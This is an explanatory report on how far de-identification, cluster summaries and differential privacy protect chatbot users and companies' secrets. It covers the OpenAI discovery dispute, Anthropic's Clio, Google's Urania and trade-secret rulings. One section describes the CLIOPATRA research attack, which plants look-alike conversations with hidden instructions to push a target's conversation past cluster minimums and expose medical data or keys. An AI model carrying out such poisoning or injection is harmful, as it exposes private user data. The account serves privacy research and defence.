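No inference means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual from the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, anyone who knows the combined salary of a company's six engineers, and the combined salary of five of them, can calculate what the sixth earns.

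To check whether such a conclusion depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymised data again after removing everything that relates to that person. If the conclusion follows equally well from both versions, it comes from general knowledge or from the population at large, and the data passes the test. Differential privacy and exact unlearning rely on similar comparisons, but the EDPB's version usefully removes everything about the person rather than everything the person supplied. In the example of Alice's divorce, it would also remove Bob's message to Charlie.

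If data passes all three tests, its holder can treat it as anonymous. Data that fails one is not automatically personal, but the holder has to investigate whether the weakness lets somebody single out an individual.

Suppose the provider shortens the technician's entry to a single sentence: "The coating furnace drops below 1,140 °C when the door opens." This sentence passes all three tests but still reveals the secret. It gives no attribute of any individual that could be unique, a reader without the company's internal documents could not match it to an entry about a person in another file, and it supports no conclusion about any particular person. A sentence stating that the manufacturer plans to launch a cheaper coating in March would also pass the tests while revealing confidential information.

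This is deliberate, because the GDPR protects people, not business secrets. But a company whose employees use the chatbot can't rely on the word "anonymous" in the provider's terms to keep its secrets confidential. If the provider may do as it likes with anonymous data, it may share the manufacturer's temperature unless a contract or another law forbids it.

Information about a furnace can occasionally count as information about a person. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which relates to the mechanic if somebody uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Similarly, if the manager uses the log of temperature drops to judge the technician's work, the log relates to the technician, and the GDPR can apply. Even then, the law would protect the technician's interests, and any protection for the temperature data would be incidental.

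Anonymising the author of a log can also leave other people exposed. If Bob searches for advice about Alice's divorce, removing Bob's details doesn't protect Alice. In May 2026, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), commented on a plan to make Google's parent company share search data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. That law calls for anonymising the personal data of the user who made the search, but Talus pointed out that the GDPR still applies to personal data about anyone else in the queries.

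### Twenty million conversations

The longest public argument about what de-identification achieves comes from the US case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them. They asked for users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

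The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI began to retrieve and de-identify them. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over who could read them. The publishers wanted the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it for passages from their articles and hand over the matches. For the remaining conversations, it would supply only classifier labels showing what people use ChatGPT for.

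The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to the copying of their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The rest would include people asking about their finances or immigration status.

In an order dated 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards were inadequate, according to the order as quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary. The safeguards were OpenAI's own de-identification of the conversations and a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence from the case. In early December Wang refused to reconsider. She found that even conversations containing no newspaper text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on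 how people use ChatGPT for other purposes. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she also pointed to an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction, which normally keeps material from the parties themselves.

In its appeal to the district judge, Sidney Stein, OpenAI argued that removing the name from a conversation about somebody's trading strategy does not make the strategy any less confidential. The same argument closely fits the manufacturer's case. OpenAI also accused the court of inconsistency. The New York Times had kept its own employees' conversations with OpenAI's models out of the case by citing the confidentiality of its reporting, and removing the reporters' names would not have satisfied the newspaper either. The comparison is fair as far as content is concerned, although journalists can claim a legal privilege that most chatbot users lack.

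Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case in which an appeals court stopped the release of thousands of recorded calls until a judge had weighed the callers' privacy. Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. Trade-secret law determines whether giving a secret to a chatbot also weakens a company's rights to it.

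### What each safeguard protects

According to the National Law Review, the judges also counted the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million as a safeguard. The three safeguards protect different things.

| Safeguard | Who wrote the conversation | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Removes names and contact details but may leave other clues | Mostly stays readable |
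| Protective order | Restricts what the readers may do with any clues | Restricts what the readers may do with the content |
| Smaller sample | Leaves most users out | Leaves most conversations out |

De-identification provides most of the technician's protection but does very little for the manufacturer, so keeping the furnace temperature confidential depends on the protective order. The order lets the publishers' lawyers and experts see the temperature but controls what they may do with it afterwards. In terms of contextual integrity, the information stays the same, and the court chooses who receives it and under what conditions. That can be quite good protection, since a newspaper's lawyers have no use for a furnace temperature and could face penalties for leaking it. But it depends on their obeying the order and keeping the files secure. OpenAI also quoted the appeals court in the wiretap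 case, which had found a protective order insufficient because it did not prevent the initial disclosure.

The EDPB is wary of relying on this kind of protection for anonymity. Under its draft guidelines, a contractual ban does not count as a legal ban, and access restrictions alone cannot make data anonymous. The whole sample would also count as containing personal data if even one user remained identifiable, unless that user's conversations were separated out. With 20 million conversations, an attacker would very probably identify at least one user. An American court deciding what evidence to release applies a different standard and did not have to find that the conversations were anonymous in this sense.

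Sampling protects a single conversation better than a shared secret. Suppose OpenAI had 20 billion conversations and picked 20 million at random. The technician's question would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. If all twelve employees had asked about the temperature in separate conversations, the chance that the sample contained the temperature would be

1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%

or about twelve times as high. This is still low, but as with differential privacy, every further author who mentions the secret weakens its protection.

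OpenAI's proposal would have protected both the technician and the manufacturer better than the court's solution. A question about a furnace contains no newspaper text, so it would never have left OpenAI. But the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's searches and classifiers. They later accused OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its own logs, which suggests they had little trust in the company.

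### Nineteen billion redactions

The next dispute arose after OpenAI tried to remove more than the obvious identifiers. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 after an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items, about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable".

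OpenAI supplied a new version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The publishers complained that it still hid their names and web addresses in many places, which made it harder to find conversations about their articles. A program that removes names cannot easily tell whether a name identifies somebody or is the subject of the conversation. "The New York Times" does not identify the user who typed it, but the people reading the logs needed to see it.

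The publishers say they never received over a million of the conversations they had chosen, because OpenAI had since deleted them and substituted others. Deletion fully protected those users' identities and what they had written. It also removed possible evidence, and the publishers argue that it skewed the sample.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had de-identified these long before, and had gathered 78 million of them by June 2023. If so, OpenAI already had the conversations in a form it considered suitable for its own analysis while it argued that handing them over would violate its users' privacy. The two positions are compatible if de-identification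 is enough for internal research but not for giving the text to outsiders, though the publishers see OpenAI's resistance as obstruction.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, including by barring it from using the 20 million conversations in its defence. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had misrepresented events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that at the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

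## Do summaries of monitoring logs protect people, organisations or both?

The publishers in the OpenAI case wanted to read users' conversations, but many people who study chat logs only need to know what the conversations are about. A provider can tell them that without showing them the text. A language model groups similar conversations and writes a short description of each group, called a cluster summary. Instead of the technician's question, an analyst might see the title "Troubleshoot industrial furnaces" and a count of 340 conversations.

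The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, and to look for misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### From conversation to summary

Clio has five main steps:

1. Extract. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. For open questions, its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns.
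2. Cluster. A program calculates an embedding of each answer and groups the answers whose embeddings are similar.
3. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Summarise. A larger Claude model sees a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. It also has instructions to leave out private information.
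5. Check. Claude rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any summary that scores below 3.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49. The steps protect identity and content to different degrees.

| Step | Who wrote the conversations | What they say |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Removes names and contact details | Loses most details, because the answer is so short |
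| Cluster | Places each user among others with similar requests | No protection by itself |
| Drop small clusters | Removes topics that only a few accounts discuss | Removes a secret only if few accounts mention it |
| Summarise | Leaves out details that could identify somebody | Leaves out details that only one or two conversations contain |
| Check | Removes summaries that point to a person or organisation | No protection for a secret that points to nobody |

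Tamkin and colleagues tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations, using the rating model from the last step to measure privacy at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. After the first step, about 1.5% of the short answers did. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

That is good evidence that Clio removes most identifying details, but the sample was small for detecting rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate, and at that size 5,000 conversations form only about 50 clusters. Finding no problem in 50 summaries doesn't rule out a problem in one summary out of twenty.

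The audit is much weaker evidence about confidential content, because the scale measures how easily a reader could identify a person or organisation. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual or a small group, 2 means it could identify a specific organisation, and 5 means it contains no identifying details. In the examples given with the rating instructions, a conversation about a user's suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it names nobody, while a request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop scores 2. By these standards, "Users asked why a coating furnace drops below 1,140 °C" would probably score 4 or 5.

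Tamkin and colleagues also tested the rating model on 1,237 summaries, and it classified 98% of them correctly. They made the private examples by inserting invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into real summaries. The test therefore shows that the model recognises private information of that kind, but not that it would recognise a trade secret with no company name attached.

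### Twelve employees or sixty

Suppose Clio requires at least 50 accounts per cluster, and twelve of the manufacturer's employees ask Claude about the furnace from their personal accounts. If their conversations form a separate cluster, Clio drops it, so neither the employees nor the temperature appears in the results.

The twelve conversations might instead join 80 conversations from strangers about other furnaces, and the combined cluster of 92 would pass. The sample of 50 answers would then include, on average, six or seven from the manufacturer's employees (50 × 12/92). Since the other answers wouldn't mention 1,140 °C, the summary probably wouldn't either.

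If sixty employees of one company ask about its furnace, their cluster is large enough to pass without including anyone from outside the company. All 50 answers in the sample could contain the furnace temperature. Because the summarising model has to describe what the answers have in common, it could accurately title the cluster "Keep a ceramic coating furnace at 1,140 °C".

The larger group protects the technician better, because someone who recognised the company from the summary would have sixty possible authors to choose from instead of twelve. But the temperature is more exposed, because the minimum is a number of accounts, and all sixty belong to people who are supposed to keep the same secret. Brown and colleagues object to treating information as public once k people know it, and their objection applies here too.

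Other safeguards could still remove the temperature. The first model might reduce the technician's question to "The user asked why a furnace loses heat when its door opens", simply because it has to be brief. The summarising model or a human reviewer, if there is one, might recognise an exact operating temperature as confidential. But the ban on proper nouns does not cover numbers, and the privacy check looks mainly for clues to identity. The ban would help more if the secret were a new product's code name.

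A provider could also require each cluster to include users from several organisations, which would prevent the summary of sixty colleagues. It could do this for business accounts, but it often doesn't know where the owner of a personal account works. A simpler option is to leave business accounts out of the analysis, as Tamkin and colleagues did for all their published results. This doesn't cover employees who discuss their work on personal accounts.

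### Summaries for catching misuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it turns off two of the safeguards, the minimum cluster size and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users about this version in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page on its privacy site. This version also processes some business traffic, though Anthropic excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

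Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. If the minimum cluster size had been high, Clio could have missed a smaller network. Without a way to trace accounts, Anthropic could not have banned the one it found.

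Clio's summaries show what many conversations have in common, which makes it useful for finding coordinated abuse but can also reveal a company secret. Sixty colleagues who discuss one furnace look much like a network of accounts coordinating abuse, because both are groups of accounts that share an unusual subject.

In the safety version, both the users and the content are protected mainly by Anthropic's limits on who may see the results. Those limits could protect the manufacturer well, since Anthropic's safety staff have no use for a furnace temperature. Anyone can read the published summaries, so any protection there has to come from the text itself.

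### The research pilot of 2026

Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot in which outside researchers used the system for the first time. The partners were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab that studies how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each group. The researchers saw only the summaries and counts, which Anthropic then published.

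According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the conversations took place in April and May 2026 and came only from personal accounts. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude conversations, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's staff read every cluster summary before sharing it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

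Anthropic also listed four harms it wanted to prevent. Three concern people: linking someone to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, and learning something about the members of a small group. The fourth, "organizational disclosure", is linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a company's plans for a new product. Anthropic describes this as a matter of commercial confidentiality, not personal privacy.

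The list protects organisations better than the European guidelines on anonymous data, whose three tests Anthropic also adopted. But it still covers a disclosure only if the organisation can be identified. A summary that gave the furnace temperature without any clue to the manufacturer would not count as organisational disclosure, even though a competitor could use the figure.

Anthropic gave the list and the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 worth of Claude use to try to cause one of these harms. They could use anything a member of the public could reasonably find. They identified no users and found no violation.

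The specialists did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence. Conversations from many users of the same tool can contain the same text, such as its setup instructions, and distinctive phrases from that text can survive in the summary. Under its definition, Anthropic did not count this as a violation because the specialists could not connect the project to any identifiable person, small group or organisation that used it. Learning that somebody uses a popular public tool is also hardly harmful.

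However, if the manufacturer's sixty employees all pasted parts of the same internal manual into Claude, its phrases could appear in a summary in the same way, even though they aren't public. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the pilot could have exposed a private tool, because many unrelated users would have had to use it and the data included no business accounts. The exclusion of business accounts is the stronger reason, because Anthropic's minimum is a number of accounts and can't establish that their owners are unrelated.

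Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, change how the system writes summaries so that they repeat less of the distinctive wording, and test future data with the specialists' linking method before releasing the data. A minimum of 500 users would block the summary based on sixty employees, but not one about a project that 600 employees of a larger company discuss. The wording change would help in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how many people share the secret.

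Minimum sizes can also fail to conceal a small group when a study sorts conversations into fixed categories. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration. Even if the system hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it leads to one of the harms on its list.

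The Imperial College audit is stronger evidence than the original one, because skilled people tried to identify users. It reveals less about whether confidential content reached the summaries, because the specialists worked from the published material and could not compare a suspicious detail with the original conversations. Measuring leaks of content requires knowing in advance which secrets the conversations contain.

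### Planting secrets to see whether they come out

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) plants secrets in conversations to test whether summaries reveal them, much as Carlini and colleagues planted them in training data. It generates artificial conversations, inserts invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unique phrases into many of them, and checks whether any of these strings appears word for word in a cluster summary.

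In the main experiment, Mehta used 3,000 conversations on 24 topics and deliberately chose a risky way to summarise them, quoting examples from each cluster. Of the 52 clusters with planted strings, 50 leaked at least one, so a reader of one of these summaries had a 96% chance of finding a leak. The average risk to a user whose conversation contained a planted string was only 2.8% (51 of 1,835 strings leaked), because each summary quoted so few conversations.

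Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added a program that blanks out strings with recognisable formats. With these safeguards, no planted string leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

The blanking program probably prevented most of the leaks. Nearly every cluster had leaked before, and all 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, so most of them would probably have leaked with the minimum alone. However, the test was easy for the program because its search patterns included the format of the planted strings.

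A furnace temperature would be harder to redact because it doesn't look like an email address or phone number. CanaryBench would miss it if a summary gave it in different words, since the benchmark measures only whether certain strings appear verbatim. That covers many identifying details but only some confidential content. The minimum also counts conversations, so one user with 25 conversations could meet it. Clio's separate minimum for accounts avoids that problem.

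A planted phrase that occurred in many conversations should leak more often, because a quoted example would be more likely to contain it. The minimum would not stop this, and the blanking program would catch the phrase only if it had a recognisable format. Mehta recommends never quoting users in published summaries, which would prevent the most direct leaks.

### Planting conversations to reach the minimum

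An outsider can also add conversations to the log. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that an attacker can use this to get around the minimum cluster size, which is meant to protect individuals. If a cluster needs 50 conversations, the attacker can add 49 that resemble the target's. When the target's conversation joins them, the cluster meets the minimum, but only the target's conversation is genuine. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that interfere with the models writing the summaries.

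They attacked a local copy of Clio and no real users. For each attack, they added one of 100 artificial medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. They assumed that the attacker:

- knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and has a list of 47 diseases the target might have;
- can open accounts and add conversations to the data;
- knows which models the system uses and how large a cluster has to be;
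- can read the finished summaries.

The attacker already has a particular person in mind and wants to learn that person's disease, so this is an attack on content. Without the summaries, a language model that guessed from the target's age, sex and symptom was right 22% of the time.

In the cautious version of the attack, the attacker answers only when a summary matches the target and names a disease. Clio originally used a model that is no longer available, so the researchers tested four model families instead.

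| Models in the local copy | Share of targets for which the attacker answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main claim is that the attack exposes the medical history in up to 65% of conversations with nearly perfect precision. This appears to refer to the Qwen models. The figure for Claude is much lower, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The attack also works less often as the dataset grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The runs in Anthropic's pilot were larger than any of these datasets.

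But even at 2%, the attacker's answers were always right. Clio's last step would not have helped either. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 summaries that had revealed a disease, and the rating model flagged none of them. It gave the top score to more than half, often explaining that they contained no names and only common details such as age. The model applied its instructions correctly, but the summaries still revealed a diagnosis to someone who already knew the target's age and symptoms.

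The researchers also tried the attack on company data. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user asks for an app, names their company and gives a secret access key for an online service. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and recovered the key in 56 cases. In the other 44, Clio's first step had left the key out. The conversations were unusually favourable to the attacker, because in each one the user asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly. Still, the result shows that one employee's conversation can be enough to expose a company's secret, even without conversations from sixty colleagues to meet the minimum.

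Anthropic accepts that such attacks are possible but considers them impractical because they take far too much effort for the reward. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker has to plant conversations without knowing when the study will run or what the researchers will ask. The conversations also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster, and get past both automated checks and human reviewers.

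Sampling makes the attack much harder. If users had 100 million conversations during the study period and Anthropic sampled 250,000, each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of selection. An attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the attack would fail 399 times out of 400, because the target's own conversation would not be in the sample.

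Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside access makes attacks more likely. A researcher who knows a study's design could plant conversations or tip off an acquaintance. Anthropic considered planted conversations and dishonest researchers only as separate threats. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the remaining protection is the difficulty of adding huge numbers of conversations, but they cite Anthropic's reports of malicious users who already operate on that scale. They also built a disguised version of the attack whose summaries look harmless to a human reader. With Claude models, it worked on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

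Anthropic has the better case for any one person in any one study. Its case is less convincing as a general guarantee, because attackers have more chances if any of many people's secrets will do, or if they can try again with each new study. Kairouz works at Google and helped design its competing system, which has a formal guarantee.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

That system is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present in *URANIA*. It follows roughly the same steps as Clio but applies differential privacy to everything that reaches the final summary:

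1. A program finds the centres of the clusters with a differentially private method and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts them, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent.
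4. A language model writes the summary from these keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The privacy unit is one conversation. The overall ε is the sum of the ε values for finding the centres, measuring the clusters and counting the keywords, plus the ε for the keyword list if the program builds it from users' conversations. The guarantee holds even if the language model follows a malicious instruction in a conversation, because that conversation can affect the result only through the noisy steps.

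Liu and colleagues measured how privacy protection affected the summaries of a public dataset of conversations. With weak protection, at a total ε of 17, the summaries covered 72% of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio had found. At a total ε of 5, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The summaries also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

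The Urania team's own leakage test provides little evidence of a privacy benefit. The team generated summaries of 100 artificial conversations, including a sensitive one in half of the runs, and tried to detect its presence from the summaries. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the copy of Clio. With only 200 runs, this gap could easily be due to chance. Annamalai and colleagues' test of a worst-case version of Urania is more informative. Their cautious attacker's answers were all correct against Clio, but only 15% to 51% were correct against Urania with an ε of 25, depending on the models. With an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

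Google has since used Urania on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*). All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, which is far stricter than in the original experiments, again with a single conversation as the privacy unit. The dataset is large enough for the statistics to remain useful at this setting, since noise that would swamp a count of 50 hardly affects a count of 50,000. The researchers also left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

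Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that even if users' keywords contain sensitive data, the summaries will not. That claim is reasonable for a detail from one conversation but too strong for a phrase that many people use. Their results include cluster titles that mention the Met Gala and Brazil football shirts, and a ranking of the artists named most often in users' requests, with Rembrandt first. Urania lets these names through because so many people typed them, and its guarantee would not prevent the name of a confidential project from appearing in the same way if thousands of employees discussed it.

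The group-privacy calculation gives some idea of how much a competitor could learn about the furnace temperature. Changing the temperature in a conversation counts as removing one conversation and adding another. At an ε of 0.04, if twelve conversations contained the figure, a competitor with 64 candidate temperatures could therefore assign the correct one a probability of at most about 4%. With sixty conversations, the limit is 66%. These are worst cases, and in practice sixty conversations among two million would be unlikely to stand out from the noise. The guarantee is the same whether sixty employees each asked once or twelve asked five times.

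*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) addresses the second possibility by limiting each user's total contribution. Someone who asks about the furnace fifty times then counts no more than the limit. As in model training, this protects heavy users better but does not protect a secret that many users share.

The list of possible words can matter more for such secrets than the noise. If Urania takes its keywords from users' conversations, a company's code name can get onto the list once enough conversations contain it. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a later system with a similar purpose, extracts keywords that can be as specific as error codes and software library names. But Urania can also use a list built from public data, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues drew up their list of artists from public search statistics. A code name that isn't on the list cannot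 appear as a keyword, however many employees type it.

Razeghi's method applies this rule throughout. Someone chooses the possible topics in advance, without looking at the protected conversations, and the system publishes only noisy measures of how often each topic comes up. A summary might then report that interest in industrial furnaces has risen, but it has no source for the figure 1,140 °C. This would protect both the technician and the manufacturer. However, a fixed list cannot reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include, and finding such misuse was one of Anthropic's main reasons for building Clio.

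## How does trade-secret law treat information that names nobody?

Suppose a cluster summary or a chatbot reveals that a coating bakes at 1,140 °C but reveals nothing that could identify a person. Data protection law doesn't help the manufacturer in this case. Trade-secret law might, because it protects information for its commercial value, whether or not the information is about a person. But the manufacturer can lose this protection by disclosing the temperature to someone who has no duty to keep it secret, which may include a chatbot provider.

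### The statutory tests

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen or leaked secrets. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) sets two conditions:

1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
2. The information has actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

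According to the full text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are proper means.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states apply through their own laws, sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with information of that kind. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

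The furnace temperature can meet both tests even though twelve employees know it, because neither law sets a maximum number of people. Both tests depend on whether outsiders who could use the figure know it. Until 2016 the US definition referred to what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information, so a temperature that every ceramics firm knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows it.

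Neither test mentions the author or subject of the information, whereas the GDPR applies only to information about identifiable people. The two kinds of law can therefore give opposite results.

| Information | Personal data under the GDPR? | Possible trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's signed email about the furnace | Yes | Yes, the temperature in it |
| The temperature alone, with no clue to any person | No | Yes |
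| The technician's name and job title on the company's website | Yes | No |
| The temperature, after the company prints it in a brochure | No | No |

Once the email is thoroughly anonymised, the GDPR no longer protects it, but the temperature is as valuable to the manufacturer as before because competitors still don't know it. If competitors read the temperature in a brochure, it is no longer secret. The GDPR still covers the technician's job title on the website, since it has no general exception for published information.

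The manufacturer has a trade-secret claim only against people who obtained, used or disclosed the figure wrongfully, for example by stealing it or breaking a duty of confidence. Liability therefore depends on who received the information and on what conditions, which are also two of the parameters in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

### A user who gave her ideas to ChatGPT

The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued one of the first rulings on trade-secret claims over information given to a chatbot provider in *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, an order of 5 January 2026. Trinidad, who represented herself, said she had used ChatGPT to develop methods for giving AI systems a lasting identity and for making several AI agents work together. She accused OpenAI of turning these methods into products such as ChatGPT Agent.

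Judge Jon Tigar dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had not described any measures to keep her "protocols and frameworks" secret. She had also said she developed them in ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. Tigar quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, under which owners lose their property right in a secret if they disclose it to others who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

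That case concerned pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had submitted to a federal agency. The Supreme Court treated data submitted while the law promised confidentiality differently from data submitted without such a promise. Sharing a secret therefore does not necessarily end its protection, which depends on the recipient's obligations.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. Tigar answered that Trinidad had to show the information was secret, and ownership didn't establish that. She also argued that she had never validly consented to OpenAI's use of her ideas, because its terms were unfair and she could not negotiate them. Tigar considered this irrelevant because Trinidad had disclosed the ideas by accepting the terms, whether or not a court would enforce them.

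IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* concludes that giving a secret to a public chatbot without safeguards is legally the same as telling the world. That follows from Tigar's reasoning, but the order is weak support for such a broad rule. Trinidad had no lawyer and alleged no protective measures, so Tigar had no reason to examine OpenAI's terms clause by clause. She also cited her own online publications as proof that she owned the work, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Tigar called Trinidad's account "highly improbable" and noted that other courts had dismissed her similar lawsuits as frivolous. Other courts also don't have to follow a district court's ruling.

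Trinidad's case also differs from the manufacturer's because she disclosed her own ideas, while the technician would be disclosing an employer's. The US Act protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a manufacturer that had banned personal chatbot accounts and enforced the ban would have an argument that Trinidad lacked. The manufacturer might still lose, because the provider would have received the temperature without promising to keep it secret.

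An employee can be punished for such an upload whether or not the information remains a trade secret afterward. REVERA's *Uploading a Report to an AI Chatbot* describes a Moscow ruling, published in July 2026, about a sales director who put confidential sales figures into the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The court held that this disclosed a trade secret and upheld her dismissal. Her employer's security team had caught her by monitoring exports from its systems. Such monitoring helps a company show that it guards its secrets, but it requires recording which employee typed what. Protecting the manufacturer's content confidentiality may therefore reduce the technician's identity privacy.

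### Privilege is a different question

Lawyers often discuss *Trinidad* together with *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a criminal case from the following month. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports on his defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations, and his lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected them.

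Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it to get legal advice. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, used it for training and might disclose it to third parties, including regulators.

The National Law Review says *Heppner* has direct implications for trade secrets, but only the finding about confidentiality could carry over. Privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court, so judges interpret it narrowly. Trade-secret law lets an owner share information with suppliers, consultants and others who have a duty to protect it, whether or not they are lawyers. *Heppner* suggests that a judge may read a provider's policy closely and hold its permissions against the user, but it doesn't decide whether the manufacturer would lose its rights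 to the temperature.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and worry that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. Six weeks after Rakoff's opinion, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell took a more generous view of chatbot users' privacy in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). That case concerned the protection of a party's preparations for a lawsuit, which is also a different question from trade secrecy. She wrote that a provider's collection of user data does not remove every expectation of privacy. Her example was Google, which has access to millions of people's emails, yet courts have not concluded that those people gave up all confidentiality.

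She was stricter about the other side's information. Her order bars both parties from putting confidential material, which can include trade secrets, into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits storing or using the material to train or improve its model. The contract must also prohibit the provider from passing the material to third parties, unless the service depends on it and those third parties accept equally strong obligations. Finally, it must require the provider to delete the material on request. Dominguez Braswell expected these conditions to rule out most free and cheap chatbots. Fredrikson, a law firm, contrasts her order with a 2025 order from Minnesota that banned uploads of confidential data to any generative AI, including secure business versions.

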